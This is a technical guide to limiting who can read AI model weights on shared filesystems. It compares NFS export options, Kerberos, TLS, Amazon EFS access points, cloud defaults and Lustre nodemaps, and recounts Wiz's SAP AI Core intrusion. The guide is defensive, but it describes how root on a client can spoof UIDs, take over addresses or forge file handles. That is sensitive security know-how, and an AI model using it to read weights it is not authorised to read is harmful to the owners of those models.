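In a newsletter about the 2024 report, RAND listed reducing the number of people authorised to access weights among the steps companies could take right away. On a shared filesystem, that number can understate how many people are able to read the weights. A company might authorise ten people to handle weights while a hundred others have root on machines that mount the filesystem.

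Anthropic says an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires after a limited time. This makes it harder to reach the weights through one stolen account. But a serving node that restarts at night has to load its model without approval, so machines need a matching limit. Anthropic's report also mentions restricted storage locations and role-based access with the fewest possible privileges. The company's security standard, reprinted in the report, calls for "weight access minimization and monitoring".

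The same standard defines basic insider risk as coming from people who have no access, even temporary, to systems that process weights. People who have such access, or can request it, fall under "sophisticated" insider risk, which the standard leaves out of scope, along with state programmes that specifically target the company. Arguably, everyone with root on a machine that mounts an open share is a sophisticated insider risk, so each unnecessary mount may add people whom the standard does not claim to protect against.

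HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, requires them to restrict who can read or change deployed model files by the least-privilege principle, under which each user or program gets only the access its work requires. Its assessors may also look for measurements of how well an organisation does this, and the two counts would provide one.

#### Copies and locations

The law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of RAND's list of attack routes includes accidental access through a misconfiguration and extra copies of weights that nobody monitors properly. A shared filesystem reduces the number of such copies but makes a misconfiguration more damaging.

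RAND's later *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI systems of all kinds, comes closer to an inventory. For weights, RAND recommends a centralised inventory of production models with access control, along with encryption, role-based access, isolated storage and separation of the systems that process weights from the rest of the network. An inventory of production models could omit an unreleased one, which may be the most valuable file on a shared filesystem. RAND also advises backing up weights regularly, which creates another copy and a machine that can read every model, so the backup needs its own row and column entries.

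The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Samwald, Bengio and Schaake, covers the unreleased models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Code calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store such a model's parameters, and for measures against unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices. That registry would include the file server but might not include the 400 nodes, since a client can read a file over the network without storing it. An operator who keeps the registry could build most of the inventory by adding a list of the machines that can read from each location.

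None of this is a uniform rule. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. In the United States, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' commitments were voluntary and their approaches inconsistent.

#### Separating the readers from everything else

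The most demanding design is the "Weight Enclave" in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, to which security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. Only systems that need direct access to the protected weights, for work such as training, inference and fine-tuning, may operate inside an enclave. The draft also bans interactive coding environments inside, which would stop the notebook machines from reading the weights, and allows only tested and signed software to run there.

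An enclave reduces the number of machines that can reach any of the protected weights, but it doesn't by itself separate one model from another. If an operator put all 400 nodes of the invented fleet in one enclave with an open share, the table would still have 8,000 pairs. To reduce that number, the operator would have to give the models separate enclaves or restrict access to the share within the enclave.

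The draft also calls for accelerators that receive encrypted data and decrypt it only on the chip, where the host machine can't read it. With weights delivered this way, a root user on a serving node would find only encrypted files, so the node would no longer count as a reader in the inventory. This is the only approach here that could reduce the number of readers for the large model without reducing its 220 nodes. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial accelerators don't fully meet the requirement. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate their memory.

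## Restricting an NFS share

The five clients in the small inventory had 15 client-model pairs but needed only seven. An operator can remove most of the surplus by editing the NFS server's configuration. Kerberos and TLS take more work, but they verify claims that the server would otherwise accept unchecked, such as which user or machine sent a request. The restrictions below run roughly from least effort to most. The important question for each is how much root on an admitted client can still read.

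### Client lists and network rules

The easiest change is to shorten the list of machines allowed to mount the export. A firewall rule on the NFS port adds a second barrier that still works if somebody makes a mistake in the exports file.

Servers resolve overlapping entries differently. Suppose an operator gives a range of 256 addresses read-write access, then lists the first 16 of those addresses as read-only. On most tiers of Filestore, Google's managed NFS service, a client in the smaller range gets read-only access because the smaller range takes priority, according to Google Cloud's *Access control*. On a Linux server the same client can write, because Linux applies whichever matching range comes first, according to *exports(5)*. Google Cloud NetApp Volumes also uses the first match, according to NetApp. On Linux, an entry for a single named host overrides any range, wherever it appears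 in the list.

Shortening the client list removes whole rows from the inventory, so it suits machines that need no model, but it doesn't reduce access for machines still on the list. All five machines in the example need some model, so all 15 pairs remain and root on each machine can still read everything. The server also identifies a client only by its address, so a machine that takes over an admitted address gets the same access.

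### Read-only exports

Serving nodes only need to read weights. A Linux NFS server exports a share read-only unless the administrator sets `rw`, and only the machine that downloads models needs that option. The server has to enforce the restriction, because root on a client can undo a read-only setting on its own mount.

A read-only export stops an intruder on a serving node from deleting a model, replacing it with a tampered one or loosening its permissions. It also blocks one way of spreading to other nodes. Google Cloud describes how someone with root on one client can put a root-owned program on the share and set its setuid bit, which makes the program run with its owner's privileges. An ordinary user on another client can then run it and become root there.

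Reading is unaffected, and the example still has 15 pairs.

### A fixed identity for each client

The export option `all_squash` makes the server ignore the UID a client sends and treat every request as coming from one user. The administrator can choose the user and group with `anonuid` and `anongid`. According to *exports(5)*, the option is useful for public download directories. Each client can have its own settings, so an operator can also use the option to give each serving node a single identity.

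Here is how that might look for the example share, if `/srv/models` is the top of its own filesystem:

```
/srv/models \
  node-a(ro,all_squash,anonuid=2002,anongid=4000) \
  node-b(ro,all_squash,anonuid=2001,anongid=4000) \
  notebook(ro,all_squash) \
  download(rw,all_squash,anonuid=2001,anongid=4000) \
  backup(ro,no_root_squash)
```

Group 4000 owns no files and keeps the nodes out of group 3000, which may read `chat-large`. Whatever root on node B does, the server treats it as UID 2001, which may read only `embed-small`. Node A can read `chat-large`, which belongs to UID 2002, and `embed-small`, which is open to everyone. The backup machine still reads all three models. The total falls from 15 pairs to eight, one more than the work requires, and the operator has bought no hardware and issued no keys.

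The arrangement depends on accurate permissions on the shards as well as the directories, because a client with a forged file handle can skip the directories. A node that serves several models needs one user or group that may read them all. On a large fleet, the operator would write one entry per pool of nodes and move a node between pools when its job changes. An intruder who can take over node A's address also gets node A's identity.

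### A separate filesystem for each sensitivity group

Giving each model its own exported directory may not keep them separate, because a client may be able to escape from a directory to the rest of its filesystem. According to *exports(5)*, if two directories on one filesystem have different security options, a malicious client may also use guessed handles to reach files in one under the options of the other. If node B has a fixed identity on one export and may state any UID on another, the looser export can give it access that the stricter one denies.

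Separate filesystems avoid this if each has its own client list. With one filesystem per model, the number of pairs in the example drops to seven. Root on node B can still claim to be UID 2003, but the server rejects all requests from node B for the filesystem that holds `next-large`.

If the disk that holds `next-large` doesn't mount when the server starts, its mount point is still there as an ordinary directory on another filesystem, and the server could accidentally export part of its own system disk. The `mountpoint` option prevents this by exporting the directory only if a filesystem is mounted on it.

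Splitting storage also has drawbacks, which vary by system. ZFS datasets draw on a common pool of disks, so dividing a ZFS server wastes little space. Microsoft says the older pricing for Azure Files, its managed file service, ties a share's speed to its purchased capacity, so 20 small shares would each be much slower than one large one. The newer pricing sells capacity and speed separately. Few operators need 20 filesystems. They might give the unreleased model its own filesystem, do the same for each customer's private models, and keep all the public models together.

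### Kerberos for a process that runs unattended

Kerberos replaces the client's claim about its user with proof. It relies on a key distribution centre (KDC), a server that shares a secret key with every user and service. A person proves their identity to the KDC by typing a password. Nobody is there to type one when a serving node restarts at night, so the node's key has to be stored on the node.

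For vLLM running as `svc-chat` on node A, a read works like this:

1. The administrator registers `svc-chat` with the KDC and stores a copy of its key on the node, in a file known as a keytab.
2. A program on the node uses the key to prove its identity to the KDC and receives a login ticket, which usually lasts for some hours. The program fetches a new one before the old one expires.
3. vLLM opens a shard. The node's kernel asks a helper process for `svc-chat`'s credentials, and the helper exchanges the login ticket for a ticket to the NFS server.
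4. The NFS server decrypts that ticket with its own key. It learns that the user is `svc-chat`, along with a temporary key that it now shares with the client.
5. Each request carries a code computed with the temporary key. The server checks the code, looks up `svc-chat` in its own user database and applies the file's permissions to UID 2002 and that account's groups.

Root on node A can still switch to UID 2003. But the node holds no key or ticket for that account, so it can't prove that identity to the server, and the read fails.

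However, root can still use any credentials on the node. It can act as `svc-chat`, or copy the key and use it elsewhere. A stolen ticket stops working within hours, while a stolen key works until the administrator replaces it. If a colleague with access to `next-large` obtains a ticket on the node while the intruder is there, root can use that too. Kerberos therefore limits root to the identities present on that node, rather than every user on the share.

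How much this helps depends on what those identities may read. In the example, all the serving accounts belong to group 3000. Node A holds `svc-chat`'s key, and node B and the download machine hold `svc-embed`'s, so root on any of the three can read both `embed-small` and `chat-large`. The notebook machine's user is outside the group and can read only `embed-small`. The backup machine needs credentials for everything, which brings the total to ten pairs. Removing the group's read access to `chat-large` reduces the total to eight. If all 400 nodes in a fleet held a key for the same account, Kerberos would barely reduce the count.

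#### Settings and costs

The Linux export option `sec=krb5` authenticates the user. `krb5i` also detects changes to the data, and `krb5p` adds encryption. Someone who can watch the network can copy weights in transit under `krb5` or `krb5i`.

An operator must also remove `sys`, which stands for AUTH_SYS, from the list of accepted methods, or root on a client can choose it. During a migration, the server can accept both methods but treat them differently, because options that follow a `sec=` setting apply only to that method. It can accept Kerberos users under their own identities and apply `all_squash` to everyone else, so that nodes without keys can load only the public models.

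Kerberos has a reputation for being hard to run. *Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default* (Myklebust and Lever, 2022) calls its deployment and administration "expensive at scale", because administrators must supply keys to every client, including short-lived ones. It adds that offloading Kerberos encryption to specialised hardware isn't practical in large deployments with many users, because each user's messages have a different key. The document argues for a new protocol, but its point about short-lived clients applies directly to a fleet that adds and removes nodes with demand.

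Google Cloud warns that Kerberos can delay operations on Filestore, and that the delay grows with the security level, but it gives no figures. An operator can measure the delay by timing a model load with and without `krb5p`. If encryption cut throughput by a tenth, a five-minute load would take about 33 seconds longer.

### NFS over TLS

RFC 9289, an internet standard by Myklebust and Lever, describes how NFS can use TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The client opens a connection and sends an empty call that asks for TLS. If the server supports it, the two set up an encrypted session that carries every later request on the connection.

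The server always has a certificate, which lets clients confirm that they have reached the right machine. Clients may have certificates too. A client without one gets encryption, but the server still doesn't know which machine it is talking to. On Linux, the administrator controls this for each export with the option `xprtsec`:

| Setting | Who can use the export |
|---|---|
| `none` | Clients without TLS |
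| `tls` | Clients with TLS, whether or not they have a certificate |
| `mtls` | Clients with TLS and a valid certificate |

If the server runs TLS and the administrator doesn't set `xprtsec`, the export accepts all three kinds of client. Installing TLS therefore doesn't protect the share from a client that connects without it. An operator who wants to require client certificates must set `xprtsec=mtls`.

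Even then, the certificate identifies only the machine. Inside the encrypted session, each request can still carry an AUTH_SYS credential with user numbers that the client chose. Myklebust and Lever state that the server cannot use a client's TLS identity to authenticate its users, since many users may share one session. Root on node B can still request `next-large` as UID 2003 and the server will answer, so the example keeps all 15 pairs.

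Client lists and fixed identities both rely on network addresses, and client certificates help with that weakness. An outsider who takes over node A's address now needs a certificate as well. But an intruder on node B already has one, and *exports(5)* documents no way to require a particular node's certificate for a particular entry, so node B's certificate would probably be accepted if the intruder could also take over node A's address. FreeBSD's NFS server has a `tlscertuser` option that takes the user from the client's certificate, so the client can't choose the UID. With either server, root on the client may be able to read the certificate's private key and use it from another machine.

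TLS needs less administration than Kerberos if the operator wants only encryption, but using client certificates means issuing credentials to every node, as with Kerberos. The standard covers NFS over TCP and UDP but not over RDMA, which some GPU clusters use for storage. RDMA moves data between machines' memory with little work for their processors. Myklebust and Lever expect hardware acceleration to be more practical for TLS than for Kerberos because so many other protocols use TLS.

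An operator can also combine the two, using Kerberos to identify the user and TLS to identify the machine and encrypt the traffic. TLS makes Kerberos's own encryption largely redundant, so the operator can turn it off.

### Amazon EFS

Elastic File System (EFS) is AWS's managed NFS service. The default policy on a new EFS filesystem grants full access to any anonymous client that can connect through a mount target, the service's network address inside the customer's network, according to AWS's *Using IAM to control access to file systems*. EFS also does not verify the user and group numbers that clients send, and it leaves root squash off, according to AWS's *Network File System (NFS) level users, groups, and permissions*.

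Customers can restrict this with two features, which work best together.

An EFS access point is a named entry point to the filesystem with a fixed user, group and top directory. When a client mounts through one, EFS replaces the client's user and group IDs with the access point's for every operation, as AWS's *Enforcing a user identity using an access point* describes. This works like `all_squash` with a chosen UID, but also limits the client to the top directory. The access point affects only requests that come through it, so a client that may also mount the filesystem directly can bypass it.

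A file system policy closes that gap. It uses IAM, the AWS system of identities and permissions, in which a machine or program acts under a role. AWS's *Using access points in IAM policies* gives an example policy that ties each of two roles to its own access point. For the example share, an operator could:

1. create an access point for `/chat-large` with UID 2002 and a group that owns nothing
2. give node A a role named `serve-chat`
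3. write a policy that lets `serve-chat` mount the filesystem only through that access point, and leave out the permissions to write and to act as root
4. do the same for the other models

Once a customer sets a policy, it replaces the default one, so anonymous clients lose their access unless the policy lets them back in.

#### Ways to undo the restriction

AWS grants access if either the file system policy or a policy attached to the role allows it. AWS's ready-made policy `AmazonElasticFileSystemClientFullAccess` allows mounting, writing and root access on every filesystem, without restricting clients to an access point. If somebody attaches it to `serve-chat`, node A can mount the whole share as root. An explicit denial in the file system policy overrides that grant.

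An EFS policy can be labelled "non-public" and still grant broad access. AWS's *Blocking public access to EFS file systems* includes an example that lets every client connecting through a mount target read, write and act as root. That policy keeps out the public internet, but not a compromised node inside the customer's network.

The directory limit can be bypassed because EFS doesn't check that each file lies under the access point's directory. It relies on file handles that clients can't predict, but AWS's *Enforcing a root directory with an access point* notes that a client may get a handle some other way, such as from a second access point, and then read and write the file. File permissions still apply, so the fixed user provides most of the protection, and different models need different owners.

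Roles have the same problem as Kerberos keys. The program that mounts EFS looks for credentials in several places on the node, including configuration files and the role attached to the machine, according to the manual page reproduced by openSUSE. Root on the node can use any of these credentials, so if one node holds roles for five models, root can read all five.

### Other managed services

Default settings at the other large clouds are similar:

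| Service | Who gets in by default | Root squash by default | Strongest identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon EFS | Any client that can reach a mount target | Off | IAM role |
| Azure Files | Any client that the network rules allow | Off | Network location |
| Google Filestore | Every internal address in the chosen network | Off | Kerberos user |

Azure Files has the fewest tools for separating models. Its NFS shares don't support Kerberos or any other user authentication, and customers can allow access by network but not by IP address. The "all squash" setting maps every user on the share to UID 65534, so it can't give two nodes different identities.

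Microsoft's documentation is also unclear about whether the client or the service checks permissions. Microsoft states that the client's operating system enforces them, not the service. If so, permission bits don't stop someone with root on the client, who controls its operating system. But Microsoft recommends root squash, which could restrict reading only if the service made its own checks. Until an operator has tested this, it's safer to assume that anyone with root on an admitted client can read the whole share. Azure's network rules apply to whole storage accounts, so models that need different readers should go in separate accounts, each open to a different part of the network.

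Microsoft's *Encryption in transit for NFS Azure file shares* describes a helper process on the client that encrypts NFS traffic by forwarding it through a TLS tunnel. New storage accounts created in Azure's web portal require this encryption by default, but those created from the command line do not. Microsoft's mount instructions still specify AUTH_SYS inside the tunnel. AWS and Oracle also use a process on the client to encrypt traffic to their NFS services, and Oracle's *Using In-transit TLS Encryption* lists `krb5p` as an alternative.

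Filestore gives the customer more control. By default it gives the whole internal network read-write access, but the customer can set access and root squash separately for each range of addresses. Read-only access can look stricter than it is. One of Google's sample configurations gives it to a small range of clients but turns root squash off for them, so root on those clients can read every file. Filestore also supports Kerberos with NFS version 4.1, but the customer then needs a KDC and a user directory. According to Google Cloud, the only Google-managed product that supplies both is its version of Microsoft's Active Directory.

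On Azure NetApp Files, a separate Azure service, customers can use export rules to turn on root squash for chosen clients, according to Microsoft's *Understand NAS share permissions in Azure NetApp Files*.

### Six open shares at SAP AI Core

*SAPwned*, a 2024 report by the cloud security company Wiz, shows how an intruder might come across shares with default settings. It describes what Wiz's researchers could reach from an ordinary customer account on SAP AI Core, a service on which companies train and run AI models in SAP's cloud.

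They began by submitting a job, which SAP's system ran in a pod on a shared Kubernetes cluster. Running their own code there was a normal use of the service. SAP's checks on new pods rejected dangerous settings, such as running as root, and a proxy beside the pod blocked almost all traffic to SAP's internal network.

The check missed two settings. With one, the researchers could see into the proxy's container, where they found a token for the server that manages all the proxies. The other let them choose any UID except root's. They chose the proxy's UID, which the network filter exempted, and could then send requests anywhere on the internal network. The filter relied on a UID that the sender could choose, as an NFS server does under AUTH_SYS.

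The researchers found six EFS shares on that network. None required credentials, and they could view and edit the contents with common open-source tools. The files they listed were code and training datasets, in folders named by customer ID. Wiz doesn't report finding model weights on the shares.

The researchers gained control of the service through Tiller, not through the shares. Tiller is the server part of an old version of Helm, which installs software on Kubernetes, and it also accepted requests without authentication. The researchers read passwords from it for SAP's stores of container images and software packages, then used write access to install a pod with full administrative rights over the cluster. An attacker with those rights could have stolen models and data from other customers' pods, and the researchers confirmed that they could read the cloud credentials in their own account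 as plain text. A separate logging server had exposed AWS keys that gave access to a large collection of logs.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first on 16 February, but on 28 February the researchers got around the fix with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz published its account on 17 July. According to Wiz, nobody compromised customer data.

A file system policy that required a role would have blocked the researchers from the shares when they first scanned the network. They might still have gained access later, since administrative rights over the cluster could have given them a pod with that role. Wiz blames SAP's trust in its internal network and argues that stronger protection on internal services could have reduced a full takeover to a minor incident.

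### Comparing the restrictions

An operator of a Linux server can combine most of these measures. Moving the unreleased model to its own filesystem and making the serving nodes' exports read-only are quick changes. Fixed identities require some planning of users and groups. Client certificates are worth adding after that, because the combined setup depends on the server identifying machines correctly.

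| Restriction | What it stops | What root on an admitted client can still read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client list and firewall | Access by machines that need no model | Everything on the export | Updates as nodes come and go |
| Read-only export | Tampering with models, and planting programs for other nodes to run | Everything on the export | A separate entry for the download machine |
| Fixed identity for each client | Posing as other users | Models open to that identity | Accurate permissions and an entry for each pool |
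| Separate filesystem for each group | Access to other groups' models, even with forged handles | Every model in the groups that admit the client | Divided capacity and, on some services, lower speed |
| Kerberos with `krb5p` | Posing as users whose credentials aren't on the node, and copying weights from network traffic | Models open to any identity on the node | A KDC, keys for every node and some delay |
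| TLS with client certificates | Access by machines without a certificate, and copying weights from network traffic | Everything on the export | Certificates for every node, and no support for RDMA |
| EFS access points tied to roles | Anonymous access, and posing as other users | Models open to any role on the node | A policy for each role, and checks for broader grants elsewhere |

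## Restricting Lustre and other parallel filesystems

Lustre servers accept whatever UID a client supplies unless the operator restricts them. The main tool for this is the nodemap, a policy that groups clients and sets which directories, identities and privileges they get. Nodemaps combine the functions of NFS client lists, fixed identities and read-only exports. However, they depend on the server identifying the connecting machine, which it does by network address by default.

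### What a nodemap controls

Every Lustre client has a network identifier (NID), made up of its address and the name of a Lustre network, such as `10.100.101.7@tcp101`. Each nodemap covers one or more ranges of NIDs. Ranges can't overlap, so a client matches at most one nodemap. According to *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Buisson, 2024), the server makes this match only once, when the client connects. A client that matches no range is assigned to a built-in nodemap called `default`.

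The nodemap then determines:

- the fileset, which is the subdirectory of the filesystem that the client may mount
- how the server translates the client's user and group numbers
- whether root on the client keeps the powers of root
- whether the client may only mount the filesystem read-only
- which administrative operations the client may carry out, such as changing file owners or storage quotas

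If a client's nodemap has a fileset, a client that tries to mount the whole filesystem gets its assigned subdirectory instead, which appears as the root. If that subdirectory doesn't exist, the mount fails. If the nodemap has no fileset, the client can mount the whole filesystem.

*Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef and Buisson, 2025) explains that Lustre's developers originally built nodemaps so that sites with conflicting user numbers could share a filesystem. Some of the defaults still suit that purpose better than isolation. The Lustre Operations Manual (2017) says the server treats users on an unmatched client as `nobody`, an unprivileged account, but that doesn't stop the client from mounting the filesystem. On the example share, that client could still read `embed-small`, which is open to everyone.

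### From the client's number to the server's

Buisson's 2025 slides include a flow chart of how a server translates an ID. Together with the manual's account of the settings, it gives these steps:

1. The server checks whether the nodemap maps this kind of number. An operator can turn mapping off separately for UIDs, GIDs and project IDs, which are numbers that Lustre attaches to files mainly to limit storage use. If mapping is off, the server keeps the client's number and skips to step 5.
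2. If the number is 0, meaning root, the server checks the `admin` setting. With `admin` on, the number stays 0 and the server skips to step 5. With it off, the server goes to step 4.
3. For any other number, the server checks the `trusted` setting. With `trusted` on, it keeps the client's number and skips to step 5.
4. The server looks for the number in the nodemap's list of mappings. If it finds one, it substitutes the listed number. Otherwise, it substitutes the squash number, a fallback that the operator chooses.
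5. The server adds the nodemap's offset, if it has one.

Suppose node B's nodemap has `admin` and `trusted` off, no offset, one mapping from UID 2001 to itself, and 65534 as the squash number. An intruder with root on node B could then try three identities:

| UID that node B sends | How the server treats it | UID the server uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Finds a mapping | 2001 |
| 2003, owner of `next-large` | Not trusted, and no mapping | 65534 |
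| 0 | `admin` is off, and no mapping | 65534 |

Switching to UID 2003 no longer works. If the operator turned `trusted` on, the server would keep that UID and the intruder could read `next-large`, unless a fileset blocked access to `next-large`.

The mapping doesn't protect `chat-large` here, because the server looks up the groups of UID 2001 in its own user directory and finds group 3000, which may read that model. Only a fileset or a change to the group would stop node B from reading it.

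The offset, new in version 2.17, suits filesystems whose customers manage their own accounts. With an offset of 100,000, a customer's UID 2003 becomes 102003. Nodemaps' offset ranges can't overlap, so one customer can't claim an ID in another's range, even with `trusted` on.

The Sanger Institute, a genomics centre whose researchers have root on their own virtual machines, takes a simpler approach. It maps their usual account to a single project identity and squashes all other accounts to the same identity. This resembles `all_squash` on NFS and suits a serving node, which needs only one identity.

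### A configuration for two groups of serving nodes

The configuration below adapts a recipe for Lustre 2.17 from the Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026), a talk for that year's Lustre User Group. The original recipe is for a private cloud in which each customer, or tenant, has its own machines and directory. This version has one group of nodes for `chat-large` and another for `embed-small`. The operator runs the commands on the management server:

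```
# 1. Lustre servers and the backup machine: full access
lctl nodemap_add storage
lctl nodemap_modify --name storage --property admin --value 1
lctl nodemap_modify --name storage --property trusted --value 1
lctl nodemap_add_range --name storage --range 10.100.10.[1-8]@tcp0

# 2. Clients that match no nodemap
lctl nodemap_modify --name default --property deny_mount --value 1  # refuse new mounts
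lctl nodemap_modify --name default --property admin --value 0       # squash root
lctl nodemap_modify --name default --property trusted --value 0     # squash other users

# 3. Nodes that serve chat-large
lctl nodemap_add chat
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name chat --fileset /models/chat-large
lctl nodemap_modify --name chat --property readonly_mount --value 1
lctl nodemap_modify --name chat --property admin --value 0
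lctl nodemap_modify --name chat --property trusted --value 0
lctl nodemap_modify --name chat --property squash_uid --value 2002
lctl nodemap_modify --name chat --property squash_gid --value 4000
lctl nodemap_modify --name chat --property rbac --value server_upcall
lctl nodemap_add_range --name chat --range 10.100.101.[0-255]@tcp101

# 4. Nodes that serve embed-small
lctl nodemap_add embed
lctl nodemap_fileset_add --name embed --fileset /models/embed-small
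lctl nodemap_modify --name embed --property readonly_mount --value 1
lctl nodemap_modify --name embed --property admin --value 0
lctl nodemap_modify --name embed --property trusted --value 0
lctl nodemap_modify --name embed --property squash_uid --value 2001
lctl nodemap_modify --name embed --property squash_gid --value 4000
lctl nodemap_modify --name embed --property rbac --value server_upcall
lctl nodemap_add_range --name embed --range 10.100.102.[0-255]@tcp102

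# 5. Turn the policies on
lctl nodemap_activate 1
```

The Lustre servers must belong to a nodemap with both `admin` and `trusted` on, or the filesystem won't work properly. Any other machine in that nodemap can read everything, so the nodemap's address range should be as small as possible. The original recipe covers 256 addresses, while the version above covers eight.

The notebook machine can join the `embed` group. The download machine needs a nodemap like `embed` but without the read-only setting. Root on the backup machine can then read all three models, and root on each of the other four machines can read one. This reduces the client-model pairs in the example from 15 to the seven that are needed.

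The `rbac` setting lists the administrative roles that clients keep. The only role left, `server_upcall`, controls whether clients use the server's group lookup. Ihara's earlier configuration in *Secure Namespace Isolation in Lustre* allows only `file_perms`, the role for changing permissions and owners. An operator who copies that value into Lustre 2.17 might accidentally turn off the group lookup.

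#### Changes from the published recipe

The published block of commands for setting up `tenant1` mistakenly turns on `deny_unknown` for `tenant2`. This setting makes the server refuse users without a mapping instead of squashing them. If an operator copied the block, `tenant1` would lack the setting, and its unmapped users might still read files that are open to everyone.

More seriously, the printed commands never set a fileset, which appears only in a summary beside them. Without one, the tenant may mount the whole filesystem. The recipe also turns on `admin` and grants the role `local_admin`, which lets a client's root user keep its powers even when the server maps it to another user ID. Tenants who manage their own users need this, but serving nodes don't. An operator who copied only the commands might give a tenant's root user powers over every directory.

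The adapted version doesn't use `deny_unknown`, because that option would refuse the requests that the server is meant to squash to UID 2002 or 2001. It also applies to users rather than machines. Setting `deny_mount` on the `default` nodemap keeps unknown machines out.

If nodemaps are already active on the filesystem, a client that connects before the operator sets the fileset could mount the entire filesystem, because the original recipe adds the address range right after creating the nodemap. Adding the range last prevents this.

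Activating the policies doesn't remove clients that have already mounted the filesystem. Vef and Buisson note that `deny_mount` rejects only new mounts, and DDN, which sells Lustre systems, says in *Isolation Explained* that clients must remount after a change of nodemap. An operator should remount every client before relying on the new limits, starting with one test node.

Releases before 2.17 don't have `deny_mount`. Ihara gets a similar result by giving the `default` nodemap the fileset `/null`. If no such directory exists, unknown clients can't mount anything.

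#### Managed services

Customers of a managed service may not have these controls. The access rules in Google Cloud's Managed Lustre control only root squash. A customer can use them to squash root on all clients and exempt some addresses, but not to assign a directory to a group of clients. Google tells customers to rely mainly on firewall rules.

In that case, the best way to isolate an unreleased model is to give it a separate filesystem, open only to the machines that need it. The Lustre Collective describes this setup as typical of large public clouds. It provides strong isolation but is less flexible, and each filesystem's speed depends on its capacity.

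### Why the address isn't enough

Root on a client controls its network settings, including the address Lustre uses to form the NID. In the example, an intruder on node B who takes over an address in the `chat` range gets access to `chat-large`. Taking over an address in the `storage` range would give the intruder access to every model, with no squashing.

In *Cambridge-1*, Traill (2022) describes how NVIDIA divided a life sciences supercomputer between tenants, and warns that network identifiers (NIDs) "can trivially be spoofed" once an intruder has root on a client. In *Lustre & Security*, Buisson (2019) suggests barring users from root, requiring keys or Kerberos, and putting routers that users can't reach between the clients and the servers. The first measure doesn't help against an intruder who already has root.

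The Lustre Collective's recipe gives each tenant its own VLAN, a virtual network that the switches keep apart from the others, and gives the servers an address on each. An intruder could still claim an address from another tenant's range, but the switches should keep that traffic from reaching the servers through the other tenant's network. The example's two groups need the same separation, because different address ranges on one open network wouldn't stop node B from posing as node A.

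At the Sanger Institute, switch rules check that traffic from each restricted network goes only to its own part of the Lustre system. The institute also gave each scientific division a separate Lustre network, so a mistake in address matching would expose data only within a division. It later judged that the extra check probably wasn't worth the complexity, but still advised at least two Lustre networks, one for ordinary computing and one for users' virtual machines.

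### Shared keys and Kerberos

#### How a shared key works

Lustre's Shared-Secret Key feature (SSK) ties a client to its nodemap with a secret. For the two groups of serving nodes, it works like this:

1. The administrator creates one key for `chat` and another for `embed`. Each key file also contains the name of its nodemap.
2. The administrator loads both keys on the Lustre servers, and only the matching key on each serving node.
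3. When a node connects, it sends a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the nodemap's name, along with a code computed with the key.
4. The server works out the nodemap from the node's NID and checks the code with that nodemap's key.
5. If the code is wrong, the server refuses the connection.

An intruder on node B who takes over node A's address now fails at step 4, because node B doesn't have the `chat` key. An intruder who steals the key from a chat node still needs an address in the `chat` range.

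The key authenticates only nodes, not users (Buisson, 2023, *Lustre Kerberos Update*). Root on a node can still claim any UID within the nodemap, so the identity mapping remains necessary. The server also can't use the key to tell apart the nodes in a group, because they all share it.

#### Choosing the protection

Lustre doesn't require keys by default. The administrator has to turn on one of four settings, which can differ between networks:

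| Setting | Requires the key to connect | Detects altered requests | Detects altered file data | Encrypts traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `skn` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `ska` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `ski` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `skpi` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Protecting the connection to the management server requires a separate setting. The Lustre manual's first example encrypts traffic to the metadata and storage servers but leaves the connection to the management server unprotected.

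Traill reports that encryption reduced throughput on Cambridge-1 by 30% to 70%. If the same reduction applied to NVIDIA's tuned load of Kimi K2.7 Code, the load would take roughly 8 to 18 minutes instead of 318 seconds. Rather than encrypt InfiniBand traffic, NVIDIA set up that network so that clients could connect to the servers but not to each other. It kept encryption as an option for Ethernet users and still required a key to mount the filesystem. Traill also reports that timing bugs in Lustre's authentication code sometimes made mounts hang.

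If a node is compromised, removing the key from the servers blocks new connections, but sessions already opened with the key last until they expire, by default after seven days. According to the manual, the only other way to end them is to unmount the storage on the servers, which would interrupt every client. An operator can set a shorter expiry period when creating the key, and the manual suggests an hour for some uses.

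#### Kerberos

Kerberos on Lustre identifies users as well as machines. Each client needs credentials tied to its NID, and each user needs their own. As on NFS, root can act only as the identities whose credentials are on the node, and someone has to run the key distribution centre. For a fleet whose nodes each have a single fixed identity, SSK provides most of the benefit with less work.

### Membership by key or cloud identity

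Two proposed features would stop Lustre from relying on addresses to choose a nodemap.

#### Identification by key alone

The server currently uses the NID to choose a nodemap and then the key to confirm the choice. Buisson realised that the first step is unnecessary because the client already sends a hash of the nodemap's name, which the server could use to find the nodemap and its key. A client that sent another nodemap's hash would fail the check because it wouldn't have the right key.

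A new setting, `gss_identification`, would turn this on for a nodemap, which could then have no address ranges. To move a node from `embed` to `chat`, the operator would replace its key instead of updating a list of addresses. Traill asked for much the same thing in 2022 because it would have let NVIDIA remove the system it built to manage address changes.

The drawback is that a stolen key would work from any machine that could reach the servers, because the address would no longer provide a second check. Buisson also plans to let administrators paste a key as text into a file in the mount directory. This would make keys easier to distribute but also easier to leave in a script or container image.

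#### GSSIAM

Wang, in *Managed Lustre*, proposes GSSIAM, which would identify clients through a cloud provider's system of identities and permissions:

1. The client gets a token from the identity system and presents it when it mounts Lustre.
2. The metadata server passes the token to an external service, which checks it.
3. The server opens a session for that identity and creates a temporary nodemap for it.
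4. The session is tied to one project ID. If the client asks for a file with a different project ID, the server refuses.

Step 4 is meant to address root access on the client. If each model has its own project ID, root can claim any UID and still not reach another model, because the server takes the project ID from the session, not from the client's request.

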